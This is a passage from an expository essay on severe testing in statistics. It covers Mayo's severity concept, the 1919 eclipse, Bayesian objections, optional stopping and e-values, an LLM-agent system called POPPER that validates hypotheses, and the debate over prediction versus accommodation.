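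Suppose she gets 9 right. The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as this one if the null hypothesis is true. A guesser would get 9 or more right 40% of the time, so the p-value is 0.40, which gives little reason to be impressed. If she gets 12 right, the p-value is about 0.04. A guesser would have done worse 96% of the time, so the claim that she has some ability satisfies Mayo's second requirement. (Mayo reports that the taster got every cup right in the real test.) Researchers call a result *statistically significant* if its p-value is below a limit they chose beforehand, often 0.05.

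The particle physicist Cousins (2020) observes in *Connections between statistical practice in elementary particle physics and the severity concept* that one calculates a p-value by assuming the null hypothesis, so the p-value can hardly give the probability of that hypothesis. A p-value of 0.04 therefore does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 4% chance of being true.

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson added a second quantity, the *power* of a test, which is the probability that it will reject the null hypothesis if some particular alternative is true. Suppose Bristol passes if she gets at least 12 cups right. If she can identify three cups in four, she will pass 63% of the time. If she is right only 60% of the time, which is still better than guessing, she will pass 17% of the time. Failing this test would therefore be poor evidence that she has no ability.

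### A worked example: how hot is the water?

Mayo's main example is a plant that has repaired its cooling system after an accident. The water it discharges should average no more than 150 degrees Fahrenheit. Inspectors take 100 readings at random times. Individual readings have a standard deviation of 10 degrees, but the mean of 100 readings varies much less between samples. Its standard deviation, called the *standard error*, is 10/√100, or 1 degree.

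The null hypothesis is that the true mean is 150 or lower. The inspectors decide to reject it if their observed mean reaches 152, which would happen about 2% of the time if the true mean were 150. They observe exactly 152.

So they have evidence that the water is too hot, but they also want to know how much too hot. Take the claim that the true mean is above 151. If this is false, the true mean is 151 or something lower. The inspectors need to check only 151, because cooler water would be even less likely to give a high result. With a true mean of 151, their observed mean of 152 is one standard error too high, and 84% of samples would have come out lower. The severity of the claim is therefore 0.84. For any temperature m, the calculation is:

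severity of "the mean is above m" = P(observed mean ≤ 152, if the true mean is m) = Φ((152 − m) / 1)

Here Φ(z) is the proportion of a normal distribution that lies below a point z standard deviations above its mean. The table gives the results, along with two other samples the inspectors might have drawn.

| Temperature m | Severity of "above m" after observing 152 | Severity of "above m" after observing 153 | Severity of "at most m" after observing 151 |
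|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.98 | 0.999 | 0.16 |
| 151 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 152 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 153 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

An observed mean of 152 is good evidence that the water's true mean temperature is above 150, but poor evidence that it is above 153, which would be an emergency in Mayo's example. If the true mean were exactly 153, the second claim would be false, yet 84% of the samples inspectors could have drawn would have had a mean above 152.

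A result of only 152 is a reason to doubt that the water's true mean is as high as 153, even though the test has a power of 0.84 against that mean. The power is high because water at 153 usually gives a result above 152. It is easy to mistake this high power for evidence that the test has detected a mean of 153.

The calculation also deals with one part of Meehl's complaint, that a large enough sample will always turn up some difference. With 10,000 readings the standard error falls to 0.1, and an observed mean of 150.2 is as significant as 152 was before. The severity of "above 150.1" is then 0.84, but the severity of "above 151" is practically zero. The inspectors have found a real excess and can see that it is tiny. The other part of the complaint still stands, because a real difference may be poor evidence for the theory that predicted it. Mayo agrees, and treats the step from a statistical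 effect to its explanation as a separate claim that needs its own tests.

A Bayesian who initially considered all temperatures equally probable would get the same numbers and would read 0.84 as the probability that the mean is above 151. For Mayo, 0.84 measures only how well these readings have tested the claim, so it would not change even if the plant's records showed that repaired systems almost never run above 150.

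### When the result is not significant

Suppose instead that the observed mean is 151. The p-value is 0.16, so the inspectors do not reject the null hypothesis, but they shouldn't conclude that the water is safe. The severity of "at most 150", shown in the last column of the table, is only 0.16, because 84% of samples would have come out at 151 or below even if the true mean were at the limit. The test could easily have missed a true mean slightly above the limit.

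They have still learned something from the readings. If the true mean were 153, a result above 151 would have been almost certain, so the readings are good evidence that the mean is no more than 153, and fairly good evidence that it is no more than 152. Whether that is reassuring depends on what happens to the ecosystem at 152 degrees.

Particle physicists have reasoned like this for decades. They often look for a new particle or force whose strength would be zero if it did not exist, and they usually find nothing. Cousins remarks that many publications, doctoral theses and successful promotion cases in his field, including his own, were based on results that failed to reject the null hypothesis. When physicists find nothing, they report an upper limit on the strength and exclude anything above it, for example at a 95% confidence level. Cousins shows that this is numerically the same as giving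 the claim "the strength is below this value" a severity of 0.95. For the inspectors who observed 151, the 95% upper limit would be about 152.6 degrees.

Severity thus adds little to the calculations in a field that already reports its limits carefully. Mayo says much the same, and regards the philosophy behind the numbers as the new part. Severity helps more where researchers report only whether a result was significant, because readers may then take "not significant" to mean "no effect".

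### The eclipse of 1919

The inspectors could assume that their thermometers worked and that they had picked the times at random. In real research, people have to check such assumptions too, as a famous test in modern physics shows.

According to Einstein's general theory of relativity, starlight that grazes the sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). If light has mass and obeys Newton's law of gravity, it bends by half as much, 0.87 arcseconds. Stars that appear this close to the sun are visible only during a total eclipse, so in 1919 British astronomers took telescopes to Sobral in Brazil and to the island of Príncipe, off West Africa. They photographed the stars around the eclipsed sun and compared their positions with those in photographs taken at night, when the starlight did not pass near the sun.

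Mayo treats what followed as a series of narrow tests. The astronomers first had to show that the deflection was larger than Newton's value of 0.87 arcseconds. The good plates from Sobral gave 1.98, with a standard error of 0.18, and those from Príncipe gave 1.61, with a standard error of 0.45. The Príncipe figure is about 1.6 standard errors above Newton's value, so the claim that the deflection exceeds that value has a severity of about 0.95 on that evidence alone. The Sobral figure is more than six standard errors above it. But these results were not precise enough to establish Einstein's value. Even at Sobral, a range of two standard errors either side runs from 1.62 to 2.34.

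The telescopes themselves might have shifted the images. Arthur Eddington, who led the Príncipe expedition, checked this with photographs of a different field of stars at the same height in the sky. A fault in the telescope should have shifted those stars too, but he found no appreciable shift.

A second telescope at Sobral gave a result close to Newton's, and the astronomers discarded it. Several later writers, including the philosophers John Earman and Clark Glymour in 1980, accused them of throwing out unwelcome data. If they did, they acted much like the developers of the Duke model. Mayo defends them convincingly. Notes written at Sobral the day after the eclipse, before any analysis, record a serious change of focus, which the astronomers blamed on the sun's heat expanding a mirror unevenly. Even a small change of focus can shift the images by as much as the effect they were looking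 for. In 1979 the Royal Greenwich Observatory had the plates measured again with a modern instrument, and the new analysis favoured Einstein's value. Unlike the Duke developers, the astronomers had a reason for excluding the data that others could check regardless of which theory it helped.

The cause was still in question, because something other than gravity might have bent the light. Newton's supporters suggested many alternatives. The physicist Oliver Lodge had announced beforehand that he would find a Newtonian explanation if the result favored Einstein. He was attached to the ether, a substance that supposedly filled space, partly because he believed he could contact his dead son through it. But his proposal needed a different constant for each case. Others suggested that gas around the sun had refracted the light, but gas dense enough to do this would have made comets explode as they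 passed through it. Each rival explanation either produced far too small an effect or had other consequences that were known to be false. Einstein's theory attributes the whole 1.75 arcseconds to gravity, so finding another cause for a good part of it would have refuted him.

Popper admired Einstein's theory for risking refutation in this way. But Mayo argues that seeing no deflection would have been poor evidence against the theory, because the instruments of 1919 could easily have missed so small a shift. Meehl complained about researchers who celebrate when a prediction succeeds but carry on as before when one fails. When a test is insensitive, carrying on can be almost reasonable, because a failure that was likely whether or not the theory was true counts only slightly against it. But a researcher who ignores the failure completely is making the psychiatrist's mistake.

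### Can anyone severely test a universal theory?

The eclipse results tested general relativity, a theory of gravity everywhere, only on light near the sun. The philosopher Roberts argues in *Coping With Severe Test Anxiety* that nobody can severely test a theory this broad. Newton's theory of gravity passed repeated tests for two centuries. But general relativity implies the same results, to within the precision of the instruments, so if general relativity is true, Newton's theory was bound to pass those tests despite being false. By Mayo's second requirement, none of them was severe, even though nobody had thought of general relativity yet.

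Roberts describes a way to construct a rival to any universal theory. Scientists have tested the theory only in some region of space and time. The rival adds a field that is negligible in that region and strong elsewhere, so it implies the same results for every test so far but different results for tests that nobody has done. If the rival is true, the original theory would still have passed every test so far.

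Mayo's reply is to test theories piece by piece. She accepts that at any time scientists have severe evidence for only limited aspects of a theory, and thinks a good account of evidence should reflect this. In the 1960s and 1970s, physicists devised many rivals to general relativity that all fitted the existing results. They wrote down a general set of equations with ten adjustable parameters, whose values differ from theory to theory, and began measuring those parameters instead of testing each theory separately.

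Kenneth Nordtvedt, for example, worked out that the earth and the moon fall at the same rate in general relativity but at slightly different rates in one leading rival, the Brans–Dicke theory. Between 1969 and 1975 physicists timed signals to the moon and back, precisely enough to reveal such a difference, and found none. This result counts against every theory that implies a larger difference than the measurements allow, including theories that nobody has thought of.

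Roberts doubts that even this works. The ten parameters make sense only if the paths of falling bodies do not depend on what the bodies are made of. Experiments have confirmed this principle to better than one part in a trillion for some materials, but only in our part of the universe. The principle is universal, so his recipe applies to it too. The modest claim that light passing the sun on one day in 1919 bent by about 1.75 arcseconds has a similar weakness, because it rests on the assumption that nothing else along the way, such as an odd dust cloud, bent the light. Nobody has severely tested that assumption against every conceivable cause. A Bayesian can dismiss the dust cloud by giving it a tiny prior probability, but Mayo cannot, because her account does not use priors.

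Roberts suggests solving this problem by calling a test severe relative to stated background assumptions. To stop people from choosing assumptions that make any test look severe, he would take seriously only those that let scientists measure the same quantity in several independent ways. If an assumption were wrong, the measurements would probably disagree. This is a concession, since Mayo wanted severity not to depend on background assumptions, but it seems to describe what physicists do.

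The history of Newton's theory also supports Mayo more than Roberts allows. Popper observed that a superseded theory often survives as a limiting case of its successor. Newton's equations are still extremely accurate for slow bodies in weak gravity, the conditions under which people had tested them. Nobody had tested the claim that they hold everywhere, which turned out to be false. On Mayo's account, the tests strongly support the equations' accuracy under the tested conditions but not everywhere, which is about right.

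### Does severity improve with more data?

A good statistical test should make fewer mistakes as the sample grows. With a conventional significance test, the power against any fixed alternative approaches 1. Glymour, in *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior*, shows that severity need not improve as the sample grows. Suppose the true mean temperature of the water is exactly 151, so the claim that it is above 151 is narrowly false. Across repeated samples of any size, the severity of this claim is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Inspectors who accept any claim with a severity above 0.95 will therefore accept this false one 5% of the time.

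This happens because severity uses the observed result as its cutoff. As the sample grows, the standard error shrinks, but the observed mean also moves closer to the true mean, and the two changes cancel out.

The problem arises only when the true mean is exactly 151, the boundary of the claim. If the true mean is 150.9, the inspectors will wrongly accept "above 151" about 4% of the time with 100 readings, 0.4% of the time with 10,000, and practically never with a million. Ordinary significance tests have the same defect, since a test with a fixed threshold of 0.05 will reject an exactly true null hypothesis 5% of the time, however large the sample.

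Glymour's remedy raises the threshold towards 1 as the sample grows. Inspectors who demanded a severity of 0.95 with 100 readings might demand 0.999 with a million. They would then accept the false claim at the boundary only once in 1,000 samples, and if the true mean were 151.1 they would still detect the excess almost every time. For any particular true mean, the chance of a wrong verdict shrinks towards zero as readings are added, which statisticians call pointwise consistency. Glymour notes that the procedure is not uniformly consistent without further conditions, meaning that no single sample size is large enough for every possible true mean. With a million readings at the 0.999 threshold, for example, the inspectors would nearly always miss an excess of a thousandth of a degree.

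Few people will ever need to detect that. The objection is a problem mainly for anyone who uses severity as a rule for accepting and rejecting claims, and Mayo does not insist on a sharp cutoff. She recommends reporting the severity of several claims, including at least one that the data do not support. Inspectors who report 0.98 for "above 150" and 0.16 for "above 153" leave the threshold to whoever has to decide about the plant, who can choose one based on how serious a mistake would be.

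## Should the evidence depend on how the test was run?

The inspectors' severity of 0.84 depends on samples they could have drawn but didn't. Mayo sees this as a strength, but many Bayesians think it is a mistake.

### The likelihood principle

Suppose two experimenters each give Muriel Bristol 12 cups of tea, and in both tests she gets 9 right and 3 wrong. The first experimenter had planned to stop after 12 cups, and the second had planned to stop after her third mistake, which happened to come on the 12th cup.

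Let θ be her probability of being right about each cup. The likelihood is 220 × θ⁹(1 − θ)³ for the first experimenter and 55 × θ⁹(1 − θ)³ for the second. The constants differ because the second experiment had to end on a mistake, which allows fewer orders of right and wrong answers. They cancel in any likelihood ratio, so both experimenters find that the result is 4.8 times as probable if θ is 0.75 as if she is guessing.

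Their p-values differ, however. Someone guessing gets 9 or more cups right out of 12 about 7.3% of the time, but gets 9 or more right before a third mistake only 3.3% of the time. At the usual threshold of 0.05, only the second experimenter has a significant result.

According to the *likelihood principle*, all the evidence a result provides about an unknown quantity is contained in the likelihoods of the hypotheses about it. The two experimenters would then have the same evidence. The principle follows from Bayes' rule, since multiplying every likelihood by the same constant leaves the posterior probabilities unchanged. Anyone who uses p-values or severity has to reject the principle.

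Bayesians often complain that error statistics makes the evidence depend on intentions. If a researcher tests 100 patients as planned and gets a p-value of 0.02, does it matter that he might have tested more if the result had been disappointing? Mayo argues in *Error statistics doesn't blame for possible future crimes of QRPs (ii)* (2025) that it does not, because only the stopping rule he actually used counts. This is reasonable if he only might have continued. But if he had firmly decided to continue after a disappointing result, his procedure has a higher error rate even when he stops at 100. Error statisticians therefore have to accept that evidence can depend on a plan that only the researcher may know about.

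### Testing until the result is significant

The stopping rule matters most when the researcher uses the results to decide when to stop, which is called *optional stopping*. Suppose a drug does nothing, and a researcher checks the p-value after every batch of patients and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05. The chance of a false positive is 5% with a single check, and it rises with each further check. The first three figures in the table come from *Frequentist Implications of Optional Stopping on Bayesian Hypothesis Tests* and the rest from *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*.

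| Number of checks | Chance of a significant result when there is no effect |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 37% |

A researcher who keeps collecting data and testing it indefinitely is certain to get a significant result eventually. Error statisticians still let researchers check results early, since doctors running a trial need to know if the drug is killing people, but they require a stricter significance threshold at each check. According to the James Lind Library, Klim McPherson calculated in 1974 that a threshold of 1.07% at each of ten checks keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%.

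The Bayesians Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage knew in 1963 that optional stopping has this effect on significance tests, but they still held that researchers may collect data until they have proved their point or run out of time, money or patience. *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016), which is about comparing two versions of a product, supports their position with simulations in which the experimenter stopped as soon as the p-value fell below 0.1, after at least ten observations. The Bayes factors remained accurate. If real effects and null effects are equally common to begin with, about nine in ten experiments that end with a Bayes factor of 9 have a real effect, whatever the stopping rule.

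Optional stopping increases the number of useless drugs a researcher will declare effective, which is what concerns an error statistician. But it does not change the proportion of drugs with a Bayes factor of 9 that are effective, which is what a Bayesian wants to know. That proportion is more useful to someone reading a single report, but it is right only if the priors match how often such drugs work and how large their effects are. In the simulations, the priors match by design, whereas a real researcher has to guess them.

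### A Bayesian version of severity

Most Bayesians who accept the likelihood principle conclude that severity has no place in judging a result. Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022) are more conciliatory. In *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, they agree with Popper that severe tests are valuable, but argue that Mayo has defined severity badly and that Bayesians can define it better.

One objection from Van Dongen and colleagues is that Mayo's definition of severity ignores context. When the inspectors observe a mean of 152 degrees, the claim that the true mean is above 153 has a severity of only 0.16. The severity would be the same if the water were normally at 100 degrees instead of 150. Yet in that case, they say, a mean of 152 would obviously call for emergency measures.

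Mayo replies that a mean 50 standard errors above normal would make her suspect the thermometers. She adds that if 153 gains support merely by fitting the data better than 100 does, then so does 154. A reader of her blog post *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing (iv)* commented that at 50 standard errors he would stop worrying about severity and seek shelter, but would still deny that anyone had good evidence of a mean above 153. The objection fails because, as his comment implies, the measurements show that the water is at about 152 degrees, and whether that is hot enough to act on is a separate question.

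Their other objection, that Mayo gives no explicit credit for specific predictions, leads to a more useful proposal. Before running a test, one can calculate how much evidence to expect from it:

E[|log BF|] = ∫ p(y) |log BF(y)| dy

Here y is a possible result, BF(y) is the Bayes factor it would give, and p(y) is its probability before the test, averaged over both hypotheses. Because of the absolute value, evidence for a hypothesis and evidence against it both count. A test with an expected value of zero cannot provide either.

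The wheat merchant's test has only two outcomes, so the integral becomes a sum. With three weeks of drought, a tray passes with probability 0.355 and gives a Bayes factor of 9.5, or fails with probability 0.645 and gives a Bayes factor of 1/18. With natural logarithms, the expected value is 0.355 × 2.25 + 0.645 × 2.89, or about 2.66. For three days of drought it is 0.11, and for daily watering it is 0. For six weeks it is 1.21, less than half the value for three weeks, even though a pass is then slightly stronger evidence. So many resistant seedlings die in six weeks that a failure, the more likely outcome, is weak evidence.

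To show the value of specific hypotheses, van Dongen and colleagues imagine a trial of two treatments for post-traumatic stress. A vague hypothesis puts the first treatment's success rate below 50% and the second's above 50%. A specific one puts them at 20–30% and 70–80%. They compare each hypothesis with a model that allows any pair of rates. With 20 patients per treatment, the expected evidence is 6.32 for the specific hypothesis and 3.14 for the vague one. If 5 patients recover on the first treatment and 15 on the second, the Bayes factors are 16.5 and 3.9. The vague hypothesis covers a quarter of the possible pairs of rates, so its Bayes factor could never exceed 4. The specific one covers 1%, so its Bayes factor could in principle be as high as 100. A specific hypothesis is also easier to refute, and most possible results in this trial would count against it.

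Bayesians can plan for error rates too. Suppose researchers compare two groups of 36 people and will treat a Bayes factor above 3 in either direction as evidence. If the real effect is 0.4 standard deviations, they have a 9.6% chance of finding evidence against an effect. With 190 people per group, the chance falls to 0.2%.

Van Dongen and colleagues also say that we have evidence for a claim if and only if the Bayes factor is high and the test had a low probability of misleading us. Mayo points out that this contradicts the likelihood principle. The principle implies that two laboratories reporting the same data have equally good evidence, even if one ran a well-planned test and the other ran a test that would probably have misled it. Van Dongen and colleagues concede that the Bayesian assessment of a finished experiment does not depend on how severe the test was. Their proposal is good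 advice on choosing a test, but it doesn't give severity any role in judging the result.

### One white swan

Mayo's second complaint is that a Bayes factor can favour a badly tested claim over a worse rival. For example, one white swan favours "90% of swans are white" over "all swans are black". Van Dongen and colleagues had introduced this example to show that how hard a claim is to test depends on its rival. They wrote that one white swan is enough if the rival is that all swans are black, but a large sample is necessary if the rival is that fewer than 80% are white. Mayo objects to the claim that one swan is enough, which she compares in *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing (iv)* to treating one patient successfully and announcing that the treatment works for at least 90% of people.

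Mayo is right about the swan, but a Bayesian can avoid the mistake by choosing a better rival hypothesis. If the rival treats every percentage of white swans as equally likely, one white swan favours the 90% claim by only 0.9 to 0.5, a ratio of 1.8. If the rival is that exactly 80% are white, and 90% really are, it takes about 80 swans on average to reach a ratio of 20. Mayo accepts that her objection applies to Bayes factor tests, not to Bayesian inference in general. It still matters in practice because van Dongen and colleagues recommend pairs of specific, contrasting hypotheses, which usually leave out most of the possibilities.

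The phrase "if the claim were false" is also ambiguous when a claim can be false in many ways. In *Notes on Mayo's Notion of Severity*, Uchii imagines five coins that land heads with probabilities of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Someone picks one at random and tosses it. The probability of heads is 0.5 if the coin is fair, and also 0.5 when averaged over the other four coins. For a Bayesian, then, one toss gives no evidence about whether the coin is fair, just like the first toss of the magician's coin. Instead of averaging, Mayo requires the test to be severe against each alternative separately. No sample could meet that standard for the claim that exactly 90% of swans are white, because 89.9% would fit the sample almost as well. She therefore tests claims about ranges, such as "more than 80%".

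Averaging can also produce results that look strange. Lindley (1957) showed that the same data can be significant at the 5% level and still leave the null hypothesis with a probability of 95%. Suppose the null hypothesis, that an effect is exactly zero, starts with a probability of one half. Under the alternative, the effect follows a normal distribution with the same standard deviation as a single measurement. With about 17,000 measurements, a result that is only just significant favours the null hypothesis by 19 to 1.

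The paradox is less alarming given the size of the effect, about 0.015 standard deviations. The rival hypothesis gave most of its probability to far larger effects, so it predicted this result badly. A severity analysis would give good evidence that the effect is above zero and practically none that it is above 0.05. This is more informative than a verdict for or against "no effect", and Mayo has reason to worry that such a test will often miss small but real effects. But a Bayesian who reported the whole posterior distribution instead of a single Bayes factor could also show how small the effect is.

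### Base rates

The best-known objection to severity comes from the Bayesian philosopher Colin Howson. Dethier explains it with an example in *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?*. One person in 1,000 has a disease, and the test for it is wrong 5% of the time for both the sick and the healthy. A person picked at random tests positive. Because a healthy person would have tested negative 95% of the time, the claim that this person is ill seems to have passed a severe test. Yet the probability of illness is only about 1.9%. Howson concluded that methods based on error probabilities are "demonstrably unsound".

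Mayo answered that an error statistician may also use the base rate here, because the person was drawn at random from a population with a known rate of disease. Statisticians developed significance tests for cases where no such rate exists. Dethier checked this against the writings of Fisher, Neyman and Pearson and against modern textbooks, and found that Mayo is right.

Other critics make the milder complaint that people really want a high posterior probability, which severity doesn't provide. Dethier replies with the example of a lottery. Someone who holds one of 10,000 tickets can be 99.99% sure of losing, but most philosophers would say he doesn't know he has lost, because he would believe the same thing if he held the winning ticket. Error probabilities measure whether a belief would have been different if the facts had been different, which people also want to know.

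Mayo (1997), in *Response to Howson and Laudan*, also turned the example against Howson. Suppose 999 in 1,000 students in some population are not ready for college. Ready students always pass an admissions test, and unready ones pass 5% of the time. If a student called Mary passes, the probability that she is unready is still 98%, so the Bayesian verdict is "unready" whether she passes or fails. If she came from a suburb where half the students were ready, the same pass would make her 95% likely to be ready. Mayo thinks the test should assess Mary and not her neighbours. Dethier adds that where a person lives in the United States is often a good proxy for race, which makes it disturbing to let the base rate overwhelm the student's own result.

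This is a strong argument about fairness, but a weaker one about evidence. A college that took every pass from this population as proof of readiness would be wrong 98% of the time, and an error statistician ought to care about that. The Bayesian also takes Mary's result into account. Passing raises the probability that she is ready from 0.1% to 2%, and passing three such tests with independent errors would raise it to 89%. Mayo says that a pass need not be good grounds for calling Mary ready. She claims only that it doesn't indicate that Mary is unready, and Bayesians who distinguish the two senses of "confirm" can agree.

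### How often can a likelihood ratio mislead?

Bayesians have a better answer to optional stopping than the simulations. Suppose the null hypothesis is that a coin is fair, and the rival, chosen beforehand, is that it lands heads 75% of the time. Each head multiplies the likelihood ratio in favour of the rival by 0.75/0.5, or 1.5, and each tail by 0.25/0.5, or 0.5. If the coin is fair, the average multiplier is 1.

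The ratio therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one pound and makes only fair bets. Suppose she plans to quit if she ever reaches 20 pounds. She cannot succeed more than one time in 20, because otherwise she would take home more than a pound on average, which is impossible with fair bets. The same reasoning applies to any pair of fully specified hypotheses. If the null hypothesis is true, the average multiplier is:

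Σ P(x | null) × [P(x | rival) / P(x | null)] = Σ P(x | rival) = 1

If a drug is useless, the probability that the likelihood ratio in favor of a rival hypothesis fixed in advance ever reaches k is at most 1/k, however often the researcher looks at the data. The chance of ever reaching a ratio of 20 is therefore at most 5%, whereas a researcher who keeps adding data and retesting is certain to reach a p-value of 0.05 eventually.

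This bound can hold for *composite* hypotheses, which allow a range of values, although Mayo objects that it covers only two fully specified ones. If the null hypothesis names a single value, the alternative can be an average over many values, provided that the researcher fixes the weights beforehand, because a mixture of fair bets is still a fair bet. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) proves results of this kind. When the null hypothesis is itself composite, the bound may hold only on average over the values the null allows. Some standard Bayes factors also use priors that depend on the planned sample size, and *Safe Testing* (2019) notes that these are unsuitable for optional stopping even from a purely Bayesian point of view.

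Mayo's other objection is much harder to answer. The bound does not hold if the researcher chooses the rival after seeing the data. If the rival is always the effect that fits the data best, the likelihood ratio is exp(z²/2), where z is the number of standard errors between the observed mean and the null value. The ratio reaches 20 when z is 2.45, and a researcher who keeps sampling is certain to reach that value eventually.

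In the extreme case, the rival hypothesis is that "things just had to turn out the way they actually did", as the statistician George Barnard put it. If a fair coin is tossed ten times, the hypothesis that it was bound to produce exactly the observed sequence has a likelihood of 1, against 1/1,024 for the hypothesis that the coin is fair. This ratio of 1,024 would be extraordinary if someone had named the sequence beforehand, but anyone who names it afterwards gets the same ratio every time.

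A Bayesian will reply that the prior probability accounts for this. There are 1,024 possible sequences, so if a rigged coin was equally likely to produce any of them, the hypothesis that it was rigged to produce this one started with 1/1,024 of the probability of rigging. That cancels the factor of 1,024 by which the sequence favors this hypothesis over a fair coin, so the tosses don't change the odds that the coin was rigged. Mayo answers that the hypothesis's believability doesn't matter, because the problem is that the method was certain to find something.

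The Bayesian calculation is correct for the coin, where anyone can count the alternatives. It is less help to a doctor reading about a drug that seems to work in women over 60. The company may have tried five subgroups or 500, and a Bayes factor for the one it reported will be the same in either case. Readers need to know how the company found its hypothesis, whether they then use the information to set a prior or to calculate an error rate. (Preregistration, where researchers publish their hypothesis in advance, is one way to tell them.)

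### E-values

In recent years, statisticians have turned the gambler's argument into a general method that borrows from both sides. It uses *e-values*, which *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) describes as "statistical cousins of p-values". An e-value is a number calculated from the data that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. A likelihood ratio against a fully specified null is an e-value, and so is the gambler's money. A large e-value is evidence against the null hypothesis. By the same reasoning as before, an e-value will reach 20 at most 5% of the time if that hypothesis is true.

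Researchers can multiply e-values from successive experiments, as long as each one has an average of at most 1 given everything that came before. They can check the running product at any time and, as *Sequential Structure-Sensitive Residual Diagnostics for PDE Inverse Problems* (2026) explains, stop or continue based on the result without raising the false-positive rate. This gives an error statistician a guarantee that holds under optional stopping. A Bayesian can often read the same number as a Bayes factor, though many e-values are not Bayes factors. The two still disagree about which reading matters, and the guarantee still requires the researcher to choose each test before seeing its data.

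This flexibility makes it harder for a single experiment to provide strong evidence. A researcher can convert a p-value into an e-value with the formula e = κ × p^(κ − 1), after fixing κ between 0 and 1 in advance. With κ at 0.5, a p-value of 0.05 becomes an e-value of only 2.2, and reaching an e-value of 20 in a single experiment requires a p-value of about 0.0006.

### AI agents that run the tests

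*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces POPPER, a system built on this method. It uses language models to test hypotheses such as "the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2", an immune system protein. One AI agent proposes an experiment, seeing only the names and descriptions of the available data. A second model checks that the experiment is relevant, and another agent writes code to run it and reports a p-value. POPPER converts the p-value to an e-value, multiplies the running total by it, and declares the hypothesis validated if the total reaches 10, which should limit false positives to 10%.

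For ZAP70, the first experiment looked for physical interactions between proteins and gave a p-value of 1, so the total fell to 0.5. The second found that the gene's activity was correlated with that of related genes, with a p-value of 0.0088, and the total rose to 2.67. The third produced no result. The fourth looked at rare mutations and gave a p-value of 0.00047, which took the total to 30.78 and ended the search. (That figure is right only if the third experiment counted as a p-value of 1, which halves the total.)

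Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on three datasets. DiscoveryBench is a collection of hypotheses from published research in several fields, and the other two concern genes that may regulate immune proteins. To measure false positives, the researchers shuffled the columns of the datasets so that any real relationships disappeared. They compared POPPER with a version that used Fisher's older method of combining p-values, which assumes the tests are independent and doesn't allow for optional stopping.

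| Method | DiscoveryBench | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| Fisher's method instead of e-values | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% |
| POPPER without the relevance check | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |

POPPER also validated about 58% to 64% of the hypotheses that the researchers took to be true. Nine biologists and statisticians who tried the interleukin-2 task did about as well but took almost ten times as long.

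The last row of the table shows how much the guarantee depends on the non-statistical assumption that if the main null hypothesis is true, the null hypothesis of every experiment is true as well. If this assumption fails, POPPER can correctly reject an irrelevant null and count the rejection as support for its main hypothesis. Language models have to judge whether the assumption holds, and they do so imperfectly. The relevance checker rated 85% of a sample of proposed experiments as strongly implied, while human raters accepted 77%. When a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, ran the whole system, the false-positive rate on the interleukin-2 set was 78%.

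Shuffled data are also an easy test of this assumption. Two genes may be active together because a third controls both, even though neither regulates the other. Shuffling the columns destroys that correlation too, so the low error rates in the table don't show how often POPPER would mistake such a correlation for regulation.

Popper wanted scientists to try to refute the theory they believed in. Despite its name, the system instead tries to refute the claim that the gene has no effect, and counts success as support for the scientist's hypothesis. If it can't refute that claim, it leaves the hypothesis unvalidated but never declares it false. An e-value could also help scientists try to refute their own theory, if the theory made a prediction definite enough to serve as the null hypothesis.

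## Does it matter whether the hypothesis came before the data?

POPPER starts with a hypothesis and then looks for data. Scientists often look instead for a hypothesis that fits a result they already have. Philosophers call this *accommodation*, as opposed to *prediction*. They have argued since the nineteenth century about *predictivism*, the view that a result supports a hypothesis more strongly if the hypothesis predicted it.

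Douglas and Magnus, in *State of the field*, imagine three scientists. The first predicts a result from her theory, runs the experiment and is right. The second runs the experiment first, then alters her theory to fit the result. The third does the same as the second, but in secret, then announces the result as a prediction. Most people would say the third scientist has cheated. But if accommodating a known result supports a theory as well as predicting it does, she has lied about something that makes no difference to the evidence.

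### Novelty in time and novelty in use

Popper counted a result as novel if nobody knew it when the theory was proposed. Mercury's orbit is a problem for anyone who thinks this *novelty in time* is essential. Astronomers had known about the discrepancy in the orbit for over fifty years before Einstein explained it. The philosopher John Worrall points out that all serious commentators still treat it as important support for general relativity, at least as strong as the support from any newly discovered fact. He also asks why the order of theory and evidence should matter at all.

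In the 1970s philosophers therefore turned to *novelty in use*. A result is use-novel for a theory if the theorist did not use it to build the theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), Elie Zahar gave Mercury's orbit as an example, because he thought Einstein had not used it to build his theory.

Jarrett Leplin objected that a theorist's hopes and intentions do not seem relevant to how well the evidence supports a theory, and Peter Achinstein made a similar objection. If two physicists wrote down the same equations, but only one had looked at Mercury's orbit first, it would be odd if the orbit supported one physicist's copy of the theory and not the other's.

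Some philosophers nevertheless held that data give no support to a hypothesis built to fit them. Ronald Giere argued that such data had no chance of refuting the hypothesis. Mayo replies that this confuses a hypothesis that was sure to fit whatever the data were with one that was sure to fit whether or not it was true. Suppose a teacher averages the test scores of a class and then states the average. This hypothesis was sure to fit whatever the scores were, but a false statement of the average would have disagreed with them. The teacher's hypothesis has therefore passed a severe test, even though it came entirely from the data.

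### Can data that set a parameter also test the theory?

Worrall's own view is more moderate. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2014), he again denies that time order affects confirmation. For him, the important question is whether a general theory implied the result by itself or whether someone had to use the result to fill in a detail the theory left open.

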